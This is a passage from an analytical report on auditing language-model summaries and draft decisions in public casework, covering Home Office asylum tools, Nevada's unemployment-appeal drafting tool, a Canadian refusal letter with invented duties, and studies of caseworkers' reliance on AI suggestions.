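The specialists mark each summary on five criteria, but a summary can fail on only two of them. Illingworth reports, from a Home Office response, that a summary fails if a specialist finds it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it two or less for factual consistency with the interview. The specialists also score relevance, meaning whether the summary includes the most important facts, but a summary does not fail for a low relevance score.

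Consistency cannot replace relevance, because a summary can be true in every sentence and still omit the one fact that matters. A specialist might fail such a summary as not useful, but might also pass it, because a summary that correctly gives the applicant's nationality, route and main fear is useful for orientation even if it omits a second ground for protection that she mentioned once. Any number of the 139 passes could therefore contain omissions. The relevance scores for those 139 would help to show how many, and anyone challenging or auditing the tool should ask for them first.

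The marking rule does fit the Home Office's description of the tool. If the summary only helps officials find their way around a case, and they then read the whole transcript, an omission does little harm. Illingworth, like the barristers who advised the Open Rights Group, doubts that officials read the whole transcript, because the 23 minutes they saved came from the time they spend reviewing transcripts.

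That suspicion is reasonable, but there is another possible explanation. In a survey for Tuckett's inspection, 73 percent of decision-makers said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the official who interviews an applicant also decides the claim. An official who conducted the interview may be able to reread the transcript faster with the summary as a reminder, and may remember what the summary left out. An official who takes over the file has no such memory, and Tuckett found that decision-makers typically left the role after about 11 months. A record of which pages each official opened would show which explanation is right.

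### Ministers' answers and the inspector's findings

Before the rollout, a member of Parliament asked about the tool's error rates, and Norris replied with the 9 and 23 percent figures from the 2024 pilot. Another question was how the department would stop summaries with errors or missing information from reaching caseworkers. Norris answered on 28 April that officials must read all the evidence and that the department's quality checks cover whether they have considered every document submitted in support of a claim, but he did not describe any step that would stop a bad summary.

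The checks he mentioned apply to interviews and decisions. According to Illingworth, Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that they do not cover the summary itself. The Open Rights Group says that the summaries have no quality assurance at all, which seems inconsistent with the 203 that specialists checked. But it is right that the Home Office would not learn from the routine check on a decision that a summary had omitted something. Officials can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. This low number is very weak evidence about the quality of the summaries, because an official who has relied on one cannot notice what it left out.

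Tuckett's report came out in June 2026, but his inspectors gathered their evidence in 2025, when hardly anyone had the summary tool. Of the 252 decision-makers who answered his survey in July 2025, six had used it and another 38 had used AI tools other than the two official ones. Inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews, and managers said they had dealt with these cases. An audit of only the approved summary tool would miss summaries that officials made with other tools.

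In October 2026 the inspector's office was considering whether to investigate the asylum tools and had asked the Open Rights Group for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office said it regularly monitored the tools' performance and would publish updated evaluations. These evaluations would be more useful if they named the model. The Open Rights Group says both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but the pilot evaluation mentions only "a Large Language Model", so readers cannot tell whether the pilot tested the version now in use.

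### The policy search tool

The Home Office tested Asylum Policy Search in two other units from October to December 2024, with 50 officials using it and 30 working without it. Those with the tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Outcomes were similar in both groups across nationalities and reasons for claiming. This comparison was wider than the one for summaries.

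Officials said the tool gave enough information and references for 82 percent of their queries. This is a poor measure of omissions, since an official who has never heard of an exception will not notice that the answer leaves it out. In Tuckett's survey, about half of those who gave an opinion on the AI tools they had used agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, and 15 percent disagreed. Tuckett described the policy search tool's effectiveness and reliability as varied.

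In April, Norris told Parliament that specialist testing of this tool was continuing. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, Turley confirmed in August that the testing had stopped. Policy notes change and the model may too, so a good result in spring does not guarantee one in autumn. To test for omissions, a specialist could list every rule and exception that applies to a question before running the search, then check the answer for each one.

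### Care notes that differ only in gender

English councils decide how much help older people need at home, and their social workers write long case notes that a model can summarise. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the records of 617 older people from a London council and made male and female versions of each that differed only in gender. Several models summarised both versions, and Rickman compared the summaries' tone, themes and frequency of particular words.

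Google's Gemma showed the largest differences by gender, while Meta's Llama 3 showed none. Gemma's summaries of men focused more on their physical and mental health and described it more directly, while its summaries of women more often played down their needs. In one pair, it described an 84-year-old man as living alone with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. It described a woman with the same notes as independent despite her limitations and able to look after herself. Councils allocate care according to need, so a social worker who read only the summaries might well offer the man more care.

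Because the two versions of a record describe identical needs, any consistent difference between the summaries must come from the model, and nobody has to write a correct summary for comparison. A result for one model is weak evidence about another, and both of these models date from 2024. The study also did not track how the summaries affected decisions about care.

The method would not detect most omissions that affect unusual claimants. If a model left the danger out of the summaries for both Ms R and an otherwise identical Mr R, the two summaries would match. An auditor could adapt the method by changing the decisive fact instead of the gender. One version of the interview would mention a machine with no guard, and the other a machine with an old but working guard. If the summaries gave a caseworker no way to tell the interviews apart, the model would have left out the decisive fact.

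Gemma's summaries can also mention a fact too vaguely for it to be useful. The phrase "despite her limitations" alludes to the woman's poor mobility but gives a social worker no reason to act on it. A check for omissions needs a category for facts like this.

### A check that starts from the source

The Home Office's specialists judged each summary as a whole. To count omissions, an auditor needs to work fact by fact and to know what the summary should contain before reading it. An auditor who reads the summary first tends to check only the statements in it and overlook missing facts. The following procedure avoids that problem.

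1. Write down the rules for the type of claim, including every exception.
2. Ask someone who has not seen the summary to read the whole source and list each decisive fact, with its page and exact words.
3. Ask a second person to make a separate list. Settle any differences and make no further changes.
4. Open the summary and mark each listed fact as kept, weakened, missing or wrong.
5. Trace every statement in the summary back to the source, to find anything that the model invented.

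The rules come first because they determine which facts are decisive. Listing only decisive facts keeps the list short, perhaps three to six facts for a 50-page file. The list must include facts that count against the claimant. In 2025 a Home Office team sampled 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked enough evidence and were probably wrong, according to Tuckett. That was one small exercise, but it illustrates that decisions in a claimant's favour can also be wrong, and a summary that left out only unfavourable facts would produce such decisions.

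Deciding whether a summary has weakened a fact takes judgment. One workable test is to give the summary to an official who knows the rules but has not seen the file, and ask which rules might apply. If the official does not mention the exception that the fact should trigger, the summary states the fact too weakly. A summary that weakens, omits or misstates a decisive fact should fail the check, even if it reads well.

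The auditor should report both the share of decisive facts that the summaries keep and the share of files in which they keep all of them. The second rate is the one that matters to a claimant, because a claim that depends on a rare combination of facts needs the whole set. It is also lower. If a tool keeps each decisive fact 95 percent of the time and the losses are independent, its summary of a file with four such facts keeps all four only 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). The auditor should also report separate rates for common and rare facts, because a tool that reliably reports every applicant's nationality can have a high average while losing many of the details that only one applicant mentions.

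This check is slower than the Home Office's. Two people reading all 203 interviews at 72 minutes per transcript would need about 490 hours in total, or 13 weeks' work for one person, before they wrote any lists. An agency could save some of that time by giving the second reader only part of the sample and measuring how often the two readers agree. It could also ask a different model to suggest decisive facts, but only after a person has read the source. A model should not be the only reader, since different models often make mistakes on the same unusual details.

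Agencies often change a tool's model or instructions after approving it. The lists remain valid after such a change because they describe the interviews and the law. The agency can therefore run the new version on the same interviews and repeat only the last two steps.

### Ms R's summary

Suppose Ms R says on page 31 of her interview, "The guard had been off the press since March, so I got out before I lost a hand." Most of the other pages are about her shifts and her journey to work. Two people read the file and agree on three decisive facts: she earned the minimum, the press had no guard, and she left because of it.

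Her resignation is not on the list, even though it is the first thing anyone would mention about the case, because she would still qualify if she had been laid off instead. Her shifts are not on the list either. The readers then compare three versions of the summary with their list.

| Decisive fact | "She found the new shifts difficult and resigned in June." | "She resigned in June after concerns about shifts and equipment." | "She resigned in June because her press had no guard (page 31)." |
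|---|---|---|---|
| She earned the minimum | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The press had no guard | Missing | Weakened | Kept |
| She left because of it | Missing | Weakened | Kept |

Each version also states that she meets the earnings test. The first contains nothing false and gives the adjudicator a rough idea of what the interview covered, so it could pass under the Home Office's marking rule, but it clearly fails the fact-by-fact check. The second is harder to mark because "concerns about equipment" might refer to a slow computer. It also fails, since an official who saw only that phrase would probably not think of the exception for danger. The third passes, and its page reference lets the adjudicator read Ms R's own words in a few seconds.

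If the agency found many summaries like the first, it could instruct the tool to quote every reason a claimant gives for leaving, with the page number, and then repeat the check on the same files. It should also measure how much longer the summaries become, because a list of 40 quotations might include the missing guard but a hurried adjudicator would still have to find it.

If the interviewer had cut Ms R off before page 31, the readers would have found no danger to list, and the first summary would have passed. This is a real risk in asylum work. Tuckett's inspectors found officials asking applicants to keep their answers short and failing to explore important facts, often in interviews limited to about two hours. So while the readers have the transcript open, they should also note whether anybody asked the claimant about each exception they wrote down at the start.

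## Checking draft decisions and letters

A draft decision is riskier than a summary because it already contains an outcome, and the agency may send it out almost unchanged. But it also contains reasons, which an auditor can check line by line against the file. Agencies have published less about these drafts than the Home Office has about its summaries, so most of what follows comes from press reports, one refusal letter and a freedom of information dispute.

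### How Nevada's tool drafts a ruling

Nevada's employment agency started working with Google on unemployment appeals in September 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). After a referee hears the appeal over Zoom, an AI tool receives the hearing transcript and the parties' documents. It retrieves related passages from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, then drafts a ruling that would approve, deny or modify the claim.

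A referee signs the draft if they agree with it and revises it if they don't. The agency investigates any discrepancy, as Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reported when the state approved the contract in 2024. The agency also planned for a committee to check for invented content and bias every week during development and every quarter after launch. The investigations could produce a useful record of the tool's mistakes, but only those a referee noticed.

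Including earlier appeals in the database could help Ms R or harm her. If the agency once ruled in favour of a worker whose machine had no guard, the search might find that ruling even if her referee has never read it. Carl Stanfield, the agency's head of information technology, told Route Fifty that the tool could find relevant law that was new to the referee. But if the search returns five refused claims from workers who resigned for ordinary reasons, the model could follow them and draft a refusal for her too.

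### What counts as success

According to The Nevada Independent, the contract's 90 percent success rate means that state workers must judge the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten. The agency tested the tool on old appeals and wanted the actual rate to be somewhat higher. The published accounts do not report how many appeals the agency used, whether the workers judged the reasons as well as the outcome, or whether they had seen the tool's draft before reaching their own decisions.

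Each of these details affects what the figure means. If 88 percent of old appeals by people who resigned had ended in refusal, a score of 90 percent on those appeals would be little better than refusing everyone. If "correct" meant matching the original ruling, the tool's score would also drop whenever its answer differed because it took account of a decisive fact that the first referee had overlooked.

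The accounts also omit whether the tests included rare grounds for appeal. Gizmodo reports that the agency ran dozens of tests on cases of varying complexity before it signed the contract, but complex cases are not necessarily unusual. If 2 percent of appeals depend on a rare ground, a random sample of 50 contains one such appeal on average and has a 36 percent chance of containing none (0.98⁵⁰). To test these appeals reliably, the agency would have had to pick them deliberately, and nothing published indicates that it did.

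The tests found that the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents in an appeal. Christopher Sewell, the agency's director, told The Nevada Independent that both faults were fixed. The second is especially dangerous for an unusual claimant. If Ms R's photograph of the press were in an attachment that the tool skipped, the draft could be faithful to everything the model received and still be wrong. An outside tester could check the repair by putting the same decisive fact in the transcript, then in a letter, then in a scanned attachment, and checking whether each draft takes account of it.

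### The referee's review

The promised time savings have shrunk as the agency has described the review more fully. In 2024 Stanfield said a written decision took three hours on average, compared with five minutes for the tool, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. In 2025 he put drafting at two minutes and checking at another three to five. By March 2026 an agency spokesperson was saying human review could add 10 to 30 minutes.

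The latest estimate is the most believable, but if it is right, the tool has much less benefit for easy cases, some of which take only 10 minutes without it. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, makes this point in *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whose lawyers represent claimants, told Gizmodo that a proper review would not save much time.

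A hearing can last five hours. At 150 spoken words a minute, the transcript would be about 45,000 words long, and a referee reading 250 words a minute would need three hours to read it. A 30-minute review of such a case therefore depends mostly on memory and notes. Stanfield's best answer is that the referees attended the hearing and so know what to look for, but they could easily forget a remark that Ms R made once.

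If a referee signs a draft that contains an invented fact, a district court may be unable to overturn the decision. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that the court cannot substitute its judgment for the referee's in disputes about facts.

### Nevada's tool in late 2026

Reports conflict on when the tool came into use. In May 2025 Route Fifty described it as already in use on appeals. That year the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation claimed in its award entry that decisions were up to 75 percent faster and that "Case Consistency & Equity" had "Significantly Improved", but gave no accuracy figure. But in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that the launch was still weeks away, because the tool was not accurate enough and training it was taking far longer than Sewell had expected. The 2025 results may therefore have come from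 testing.

The shrinking backlog is not good evidence for the tool either, because most of the drop came before the tool launched. Sewell inherited more than 40,000 waiting appeals in 2023, and fewer than 5,000 remained when Gizmodo reported on the new contract.

Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026) reports that the agency was using the tool by September 2026. State senator Dina Neal said nobody had reviewed cases where the system had failed or where staff had trusted it too readily. Another senator, Edgar Flores, said lawmakers had heard of people who lost their benefits and could not reach a person during the appeal, though the article does not establish that the tool was responsible. A committee has approved a request for a bill on transparency and bias in automated decisions, and the legislature will consider it in the session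 that opens on 1 February 2027. Nevada has not published anything that shows whether claimants like Ms R do better or worse with the tool.

### The immunologist and the robot panels

In February 2026 Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused Kémy Adé's application for permanent residence on the grounds that her duties did not match the work experience she was claiming. Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, was a postdoctoral researcher and guest teacher at McMaster University. The refusal letter listed her duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting. The letter became public because she could see at once that it described somebody else's job.

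Adé had never done any of this work or mentioned it in her application, according to *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), which recounts the Toronto Star's original report. The letter also disclosed that generative AI had supported the review of the application and stated that an officer had verified all the generated content. The decision is believed to be the first immigration refusal in which the department explicitly acknowledged using generative AI.

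Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, thinks the software "hallucinated" the duties in her job description, meaning it made them up. Language models do present invented details as fact, but the false duties alone do not prove that this happened here.

Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, gives a different account. Canada's National Occupational Classification gives each occupation a code and a list of typical duties. The site says the department used a completely different code from the one in Adé's application. If so, the letter might have accurately described the wrong occupation. The site acknowledges it may be missing information.

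It is also possible that someone, or some software, mixed her file with another applicant's. The phrase "robot panels" is oddly specific and could easily come from a real electrical worker's reference letter, though this is only a guess. Immergity Insights' *IRCC Used the Wrong File to Refuse My Application*, a consultant's blog post, relays a forum user's story of a different refusal, in which the officer's notes seemed to describe another person. The forum post is unverified and therefore weak evidence, but officials could certainly mix up files before they had language models.

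The department could probably find the source of the wording by searching for it. If it appears in another applicant's documents, the files were probably mixed. If it follows the official duties of another occupation, the occupation code is the likely source. If it appears in neither, and the tool's log shows that the model received only Adé's documents, the model most likely made it up. For that last check, the department would need to have kept the log, including the exact input and output.

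None of these explanations would by itself show that the tool tends toward the usual case. There is no evidence that it wrote about control circuits because electrical workers apply more often than immunologists. Whatever the cause, an officer approved a letter whose central fact was wrong, and anyone who compared the letter with her application should have seen the mistake.

### What the department said about generative AI

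The department said that a human officer made the decision and that generative AI played no part in the decision-making, according to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026). The article also reports that the department reopened the file after Vukelic asked it to reconsider. The published accounts do not give the final outcome. The article's headline calls Adé Nigerian, but its text says she is from France.

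In November 2024 IRCC told Parliament that it did not use "external generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, in support of decision-making", according to openparliament.ca (2024). That statement did not rule out in-house tools. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a ministerial briefing dated 12 February, omits the word "external" and says that the department does not allow generative AI tools to support decisions on applications. It also lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the technologies in use and describes an internal chatbot, launched in early 2026, that helps employees with writing, summarising and analysis.

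IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published that month, helps explain how the department could hold both positions. It classifies creating summaries and producing documents as low-risk administrative tasks that are "not part of the decision-making process". It also promises that staff will rigorously validate AI-generated information against reliable sources.

That classification is hard to defend for a case like Adé's. The officer had to compare her duties with those of the occupation she claimed. If a tool supplied the description of her duties, it supplied half of the comparison, even if it never proposed a refusal. The department has kept to its position. It later told New Canadian Media that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application (*Canada says a human always decides your visa*).

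A separate change makes such mistakes easier to investigate. According to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals*, the department has sent the officer's decision note with most permanent residence refusals since 26 May 2026. The department may remove sensitive parts of the note, and the policy does not cover humanitarian applications like Kanthasamy's. An applicant who receives the note can compare it with the letter and her evidence. She does not need to prove that a model wrote the mistake, because Canadian courts already set aside refusals that disregard the evidence.

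### Letters about tax

There is even less evidence on tax. In December 2023 a tax adviser named Elsbury asked HMRC, the UK tax authority, whether staff who check claims for research and development tax credits used large language models. He suspected staff were using them to write letters to companies. HMRC first said it held relevant information but would not release it, then refused to confirm or deny that it held any. The Information Commissioner sided with HMRC, but in *Elsbury v Information Commissioner* (2025) the First-tier Tribunal overruled the Commissioner and told HMRC to confirm or deny whether it held the information.

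The tribunal was concerned that secrecy would damage taxpayers' trust and might discourage legitimate claims. Its ruling did not establish that HMRC had used a model on anybody's claim, or that a model had caused a wrong refusal. Whether HMRC used one matters because these credits are for work whose outcome an expert could not readily have predicted. A model that assessed a project by its resemblance to typical projects could easily misjudge a valid claim.

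Press reports in November 2025 said that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was bringing in AI tools from the software company Salesforce. The offices due to get them included the Independent Office of Appeals, which tries to settle disputes between taxpayers and the IRS. Salesforce said its tools would not make final decisions. The reports contained no measurements of how well the tools handled a taxpayer's file.

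The IRS has much longer experience with the Reasonable Cause Assistant, a program that helps officials decide whether to cancel penalties for filing or paying late. The official answers a series of questions about the taxpayer's explanation, and the program, which is not a language model, returns a conclusion that the official can override. In 2010 the National Taxpayer Advocate, an official inside the IRS who speaks for taxpayers, reported to Congress that staff relied on the program too heavily and made inaccurate decisions as a result.

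A 2012 government audit examined a related form of relief, in which the IRS could waive a penalty for taxpayers with a clean record for the previous three years, whatever their reason for being late. The auditors estimated that for the 2010 tax year, about 250,000 people with late-filing penalties and 1.2 million with late-payment penalties qualified for the waiver but did not receive it. The main problem was that few people knew to ask, so better software for answering requests would not have helped those who never made one.

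The IRS also considered the waiver for a clean record before the taxpayer's excuse. Suppose a flood destroys a woman's records and she files late after years of filing on time. She asks for relief because of the flood, but the IRS cancels her penalty because of her clean record. Nobody has assessed her excuse, and she has used up a waiver that she might need if she files late again two years later. A test of outcomes would still count the decision as correct because she pays no penalty.

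These examples show that tax officials can rely too much on decision software and that taxpayers may struggle to find out what software officials use. None of them compares a language model's drafts with taxpayers' files, and neither American report gives an error rate for unusual excuses. Anyone told that a drafting aid works well on tax penalties should therefore ask for the test results.

### Tracing the reasons in both directions

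An auditor can review a draft's reasons by first checking that the file supports each statement, which catches unsupported ones such as Adé's robot panels. The auditor can then go through the file for facts that the draft leaves out, such as the missing guard on Ms R's press.

The auditor starts by dividing the draft into single statements. "You resigned after your employer changed your shifts" contains three: that the claimant resigned, that the employer changed her shifts, and that the change led her to resign. For each statement, the auditor finds the page that supports it and confirms that the page concerns this claimant and not someone with a similar name or file number. If the only support is a summary, the auditor checks the original document. If a crucial line in a hearing transcript looks odd, the auditor listens to the recording, because transcripts can be wrong.

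Negative statements take more work to check, because confirming that a claimant "reported no danger" means searching the whole file. Statements about the law also need checking, since Nevada's tool sometimes cited the wrong law. The auditor opens the current text of each provision and reads its exceptions, even if the draft mentions none.

Suppose the tool drafts this refusal for Ms R: "You resigned on 4 June after your employer changed your shifts. You reported no danger at work. You therefore had no qualifying reason for leaving."

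| Statement in the draft | What the file contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She resigned on 4 June | The same date on her application and her employer's reply | Supported |
| Her employer had changed her shifts | Her account of the new shifts on pages 8 to 12 of the interview | Supported |
| She left because of the shifts | A different reason on page 31 | Contradicted |
| She reported no danger | Her statement on page 31 that the press had no guard | Contradicted |

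The final sentence of the draft is a conclusion, and it fails because it rests on the two contradicted statements.

Suppose the supplier makes the tool more cautious in response, and the next draft reads: "You resigned on 4 June. Your employer had changed your shifts. We do not consider that you had a qualifying reason for leaving." Every factual statement in it is true. A test that counted only unsupported statements would rate this draft as an improvement, although Ms R still loses and now has less reasoning to challenge. Shorter, blander drafts tend to do well on such a test because they contain fewer statements that could be wrong.

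The auditor therefore also needs to start from the file, list the decisive facts as for a summary, and look for the passage in the draft that deals with each one. "We have noted your concerns about equipment" alludes to the guard but does not state whether its absence met the legal test. Where a claim depends on a combination of facts, the draft should also address their combined effect, which the officer in Kanthasamy's case failed to consider.

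The list should include the claimant's main explanation even if it doesn't decide the case. The taxpayer who lost her records in the flood may rightly get a waiver because of her clean record, but she asked about the flood. An official could grant the waiver and still tell her whether the flood alone would have been a sufficient excuse.

Tracing 20 statements at a minute each would take 20 minutes, which is within the time Nevada allows for review. Searching the file for facts the draft leaves unanswered takes longer, and in a case with a five-hour hearing it could use up most of the time the tool had saved. An agency can reduce the work by making the tool cite a page for every factual statement, as long as someone opens the pages. In Nevada, the referee needs to open them before signing the ruling, because a court may later have to accept its facts as they stand.

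## Whether caseworkers catch a wrong suggestion

According to Kémy Adé's refusal letter, an officer had verified the generated content, but the letter described somebody else's job. One case can't show how often people catch such mistakes. To measure that, researchers need to know in advance which suggestions are wrong and compare people who see those suggestions with people who work without them.

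A caseworker with a drafting aid can err by following a wrong suggestion (over-reliance) or rejecting a correct one (under-reliance). If the tool is usually right about ordinary resignations and often wrong about people like Ms R, under-reliance mainly harms ordinary claimants, while over-reliance mainly harms her.

### The food benefit trial

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofits that help people in Los Angeles with the food benefit SNAP. The caseworkers advise clients and do not decide claims, but if they wrongly tell a client that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply.

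Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. The researchers made the questions deliberately difficult by basing the topics on mistakes that auditors had found in real cases. At least two specialists confirmed each correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work unaided and the other 94 to see a suggested answer with each question.

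The suggestions came from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the caseworkers did not use either model live. For each question, the researchers and specialists picked the most helpful correct answer the models had produced and, where one was available, the most plausible wrong answer. They then varied how many wrong answers each caseworker saw, so that the suggestions were accurate at one of ten levels between 53 and 100 percent. Both models are now outdated, but the researchers measured how people respond to good and bad advice, which is less likely to change with each new model.

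| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' average accuracy | Gain over unaided |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% | – |
| 53 to 73% | 57% | 8 points |
| 80 to 93% | 73% | 24 points |
| 96 to 100% | 76% | 27 points |

Random guessing would have scored 20 to 25 percent. Even the worst suggestions helped on average, because they were right more often than the unaided caseworkers.

Caseworkers' accuracy rose with the accuracy of the suggestions, but levelled off once about 80 percent of the suggestions were correct. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers scored 22 percent unaided and 65 percent when all the suggestions were correct, although they could have scored 100 percent by following every one. The researchers consider the failure to use correct suggestions a much larger problem than over-reliance, given how accurate chatbots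 may become. That is reasonable for average accuracy, but less so for types of claim that the tool is especially likely to get wrong.

### The effect of a wrong suggestion

The researchers measured the effect of a single suggestion using the 35 questions on which some caseworkers saw a wrong one. They rated each question easy, medium or hard according to how well the unaided group had done on it.

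| Questions | Unaided accuracy | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | How often the tool must be right to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. Caseworkers' accuracy with the tool is aC + (1 − a)W, where a is the share of questions the tool gets right, C is their accuracy when its suggestion is correct, and W is their accuracy when its suggestion is wrong. This exceeds their accuracy without the tool, U, only if a is greater than (U − W)/(C − W).

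A tool can therefore help with hard questions even if it is usually wrong, but on easy questions it must be right more than four times in five to help. Ms R's claim is easy in this sense once an adjudicator has noticed her sentence about danger. Suppose a tool proposes the right outcome for 98 percent of ordinary resignations but only 60 percent of claims like hers. If adjudicators responded as these caseworkers did on easy questions, their accuracy would rise from 75 to 84 percent on ordinary claims and fall from 75 to 63 percent on claims like hers.

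There were only four easy questions, and some may have counted as easy just because the unaided group got lucky on them, which would exaggerate the harm from wrong suggestions. But that luck cannot explain why caseworkers who saw a suggestion scored 85 percent when it was right and 30 percent when it was wrong.

The caseworkers could barely tell how accurate their suggestions were. The correlation between perceived and true accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They agreed with a poor set of suggestions about as often as with a good one. Those who had accepted more of the earlier suggestions were more likely to accept the next, so habit seems to have played a part. Caseworkers with suggestions spent a median of 37 seconds on each question, compared with 38 for the unaided group, which leaves little time for careful checking.

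Caseworkers might do better in real work than in the trial, because they could consult a manual or a colleague. The trial's suggestions included no policy citations to check, and the wrong ones were the most plausible available, whereas a live tool would also make some obvious mistakes. But interruptions and backlogs in real offices could make caseworkers do worse. More than a third of the participants failed a check that they were reading carefully, but excluding them barely changed the results.

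### Answers that depend on several facts

Each question came with a short card listing the client's age, gender, citizenship, disability status and employment. For 38 of the 45 questions, the researchers changed the age or gender in ways that did not affect the correct answer, and the caseworkers did about equally well on both versions.

The correct answer depended on a combination of the client's attributes for only four questions. One was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A client aged 60 or over who received disability or retirement benefits could, but a younger adult who was not legally disabled could not.

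Unaided caseworkers got 33 percent of these answers right. With a correct suggestion they got 68 percent right, and with a wrong one they got 7 percent right, which is worse than guessing. The 7 percent is based on very few answers, because only the 37 caseworkers who saw six or more wrong suggestions could have seen one on these questions, and each saw at most two. About five answers out of at most 74 were therefore correct. By the same calculation, a tool would have to be right on about 43 percent of such questions to improve on unaided work.

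Of the trial's questions, these four come closest to describing unusual claimants, but older people with disabilities are not rare among SNAP clients. The caseworkers also did worse on these questions than on the others in all three conditions, so the results do not show that they trusted the tool more when several facts interacted.

### Advice that caseworkers ignore

The trial developed from a real chatbot built by the company Nava, which answered 85 percent of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, but 76 percent without the answer options. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, the company's report by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, gives the improvement in caseworkers' accuracy as 40 percent. In the trial, average accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, from 49 to 70 percent, so the 40 percent is probably a relative increase. An official who took it to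 mean 40 percentage points would expect nearly twice the gain found in the trial.

The report also describes a 14-week pilot of the chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations. About 65 percent of those with access used it, asking an average of 14 questions each, and use declined over time. Nava PBC found that some caseworkers forgot about the chatbot, feared that its rules were out of date, preferred official websites or felt they already knew the answer. The last reason is the most worrying for an unusual claimant, because a caseworker who takes Ms R's claim for an ordinary resignation will feel sure that she doesn't qualify and won't ask the chatbot about exceptions.

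Officials also disregard predictive tools, which give a score instead of text. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores*, report that child welfare workers were unlikely to change their decisions to match a risk score. The workers thought the scores gave too much weight to past records and left out context. That scepticism could protect an unusual family, because a worker who thinks a score leaves out context has a reason to look into the family's circumstances herself. A language model's draft may not prompt the same caution, because it retells the claimant's story in fluent prose and an official could easily assume that it covers everything relevant.

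How much officials rely on a tool varies with the tool and the office, so an agency cannot safely assume that another agency's figure applies to its own staff. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes a randomised study of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, but changed little for the rest, and later reports of maltreatment fell. In a field experiment by Arni and Körtner (2026), *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, caseworkers at public employment agencies received predictions of how long people would stay unemployed. They changed how they worked, but not in the way the designers had intended.

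### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Gosciak and colleagues propose adding word-for-word policy citations to each suggestion so that a motivated caseworker can check it. A study of doctors gives some idea of how caseworkers might respond. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first chose an answer unaided. They then saw the tool's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

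The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The researchers then separated the cases by whether the physician thought at least one citation supported the tool's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Physician wrong, tool right: changed to the right answer | Physician right, tool wrong: kept the right answer |
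|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the tool | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the tool | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought the citations supported the advice, they accepted far more of the good advice and resisted far less of the bad advice. This is only an association, because every physician saw citations and the researchers did not vary their quality. A physician who already doubted her first answer might have been more willing both to see support in a passage and to switch to the suggested answer. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions. Researchers would need to randomly assign physicians good citations, irrelevant citations or none to find out how much the citations themselves matter.

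The result is still a warning for benefits work, where a wrong refusal can cite a genuine rule. Suppose the draft refusal for Ms R quotes the rule that people who resign do not normally qualify. The rule is real and relevant, and most readers would say it supports the refusal, but it doesn't settle whether an exception applies. Page references to the interview have a similar weakness. They let the adjudicator confirm what the draft says about Ms R, but they don't point to facts the draft leaves out.

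### The Colorado trial

Magesh and colleagues tested their question-drafting tool on Ms R's type of claim. They drew 200 old claims from Colorado's records of people who had resigned, and asked eight adjudicators to write follow-up questions for the worker, the employer or both. The adjudicators used the tool in alternate weeks. The researchers assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two using the tool and two working without it, and collected 788 drafts. Six senior reviewers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

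In 54 percent of 90 comparisons, the reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent. They preferred the original questions in 31 percent and had no preference in the rest. All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and an agency could easily have bought it on these results alone.

But the unaided adjudicators also improved on past practice by a similar margin. Reviewers preferred the unaided drafts to the original questions in 56 percent of 105 comparisons and preferred the originals in 26 percent. In 750 direct comparisons of aided and unaided drafts, reviewers found no clear difference in quality. The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance, although half of the adjudicators thought it saved them time. Aided adjudicators asked slightly more questions, 4.3 on average instead of 3.8.

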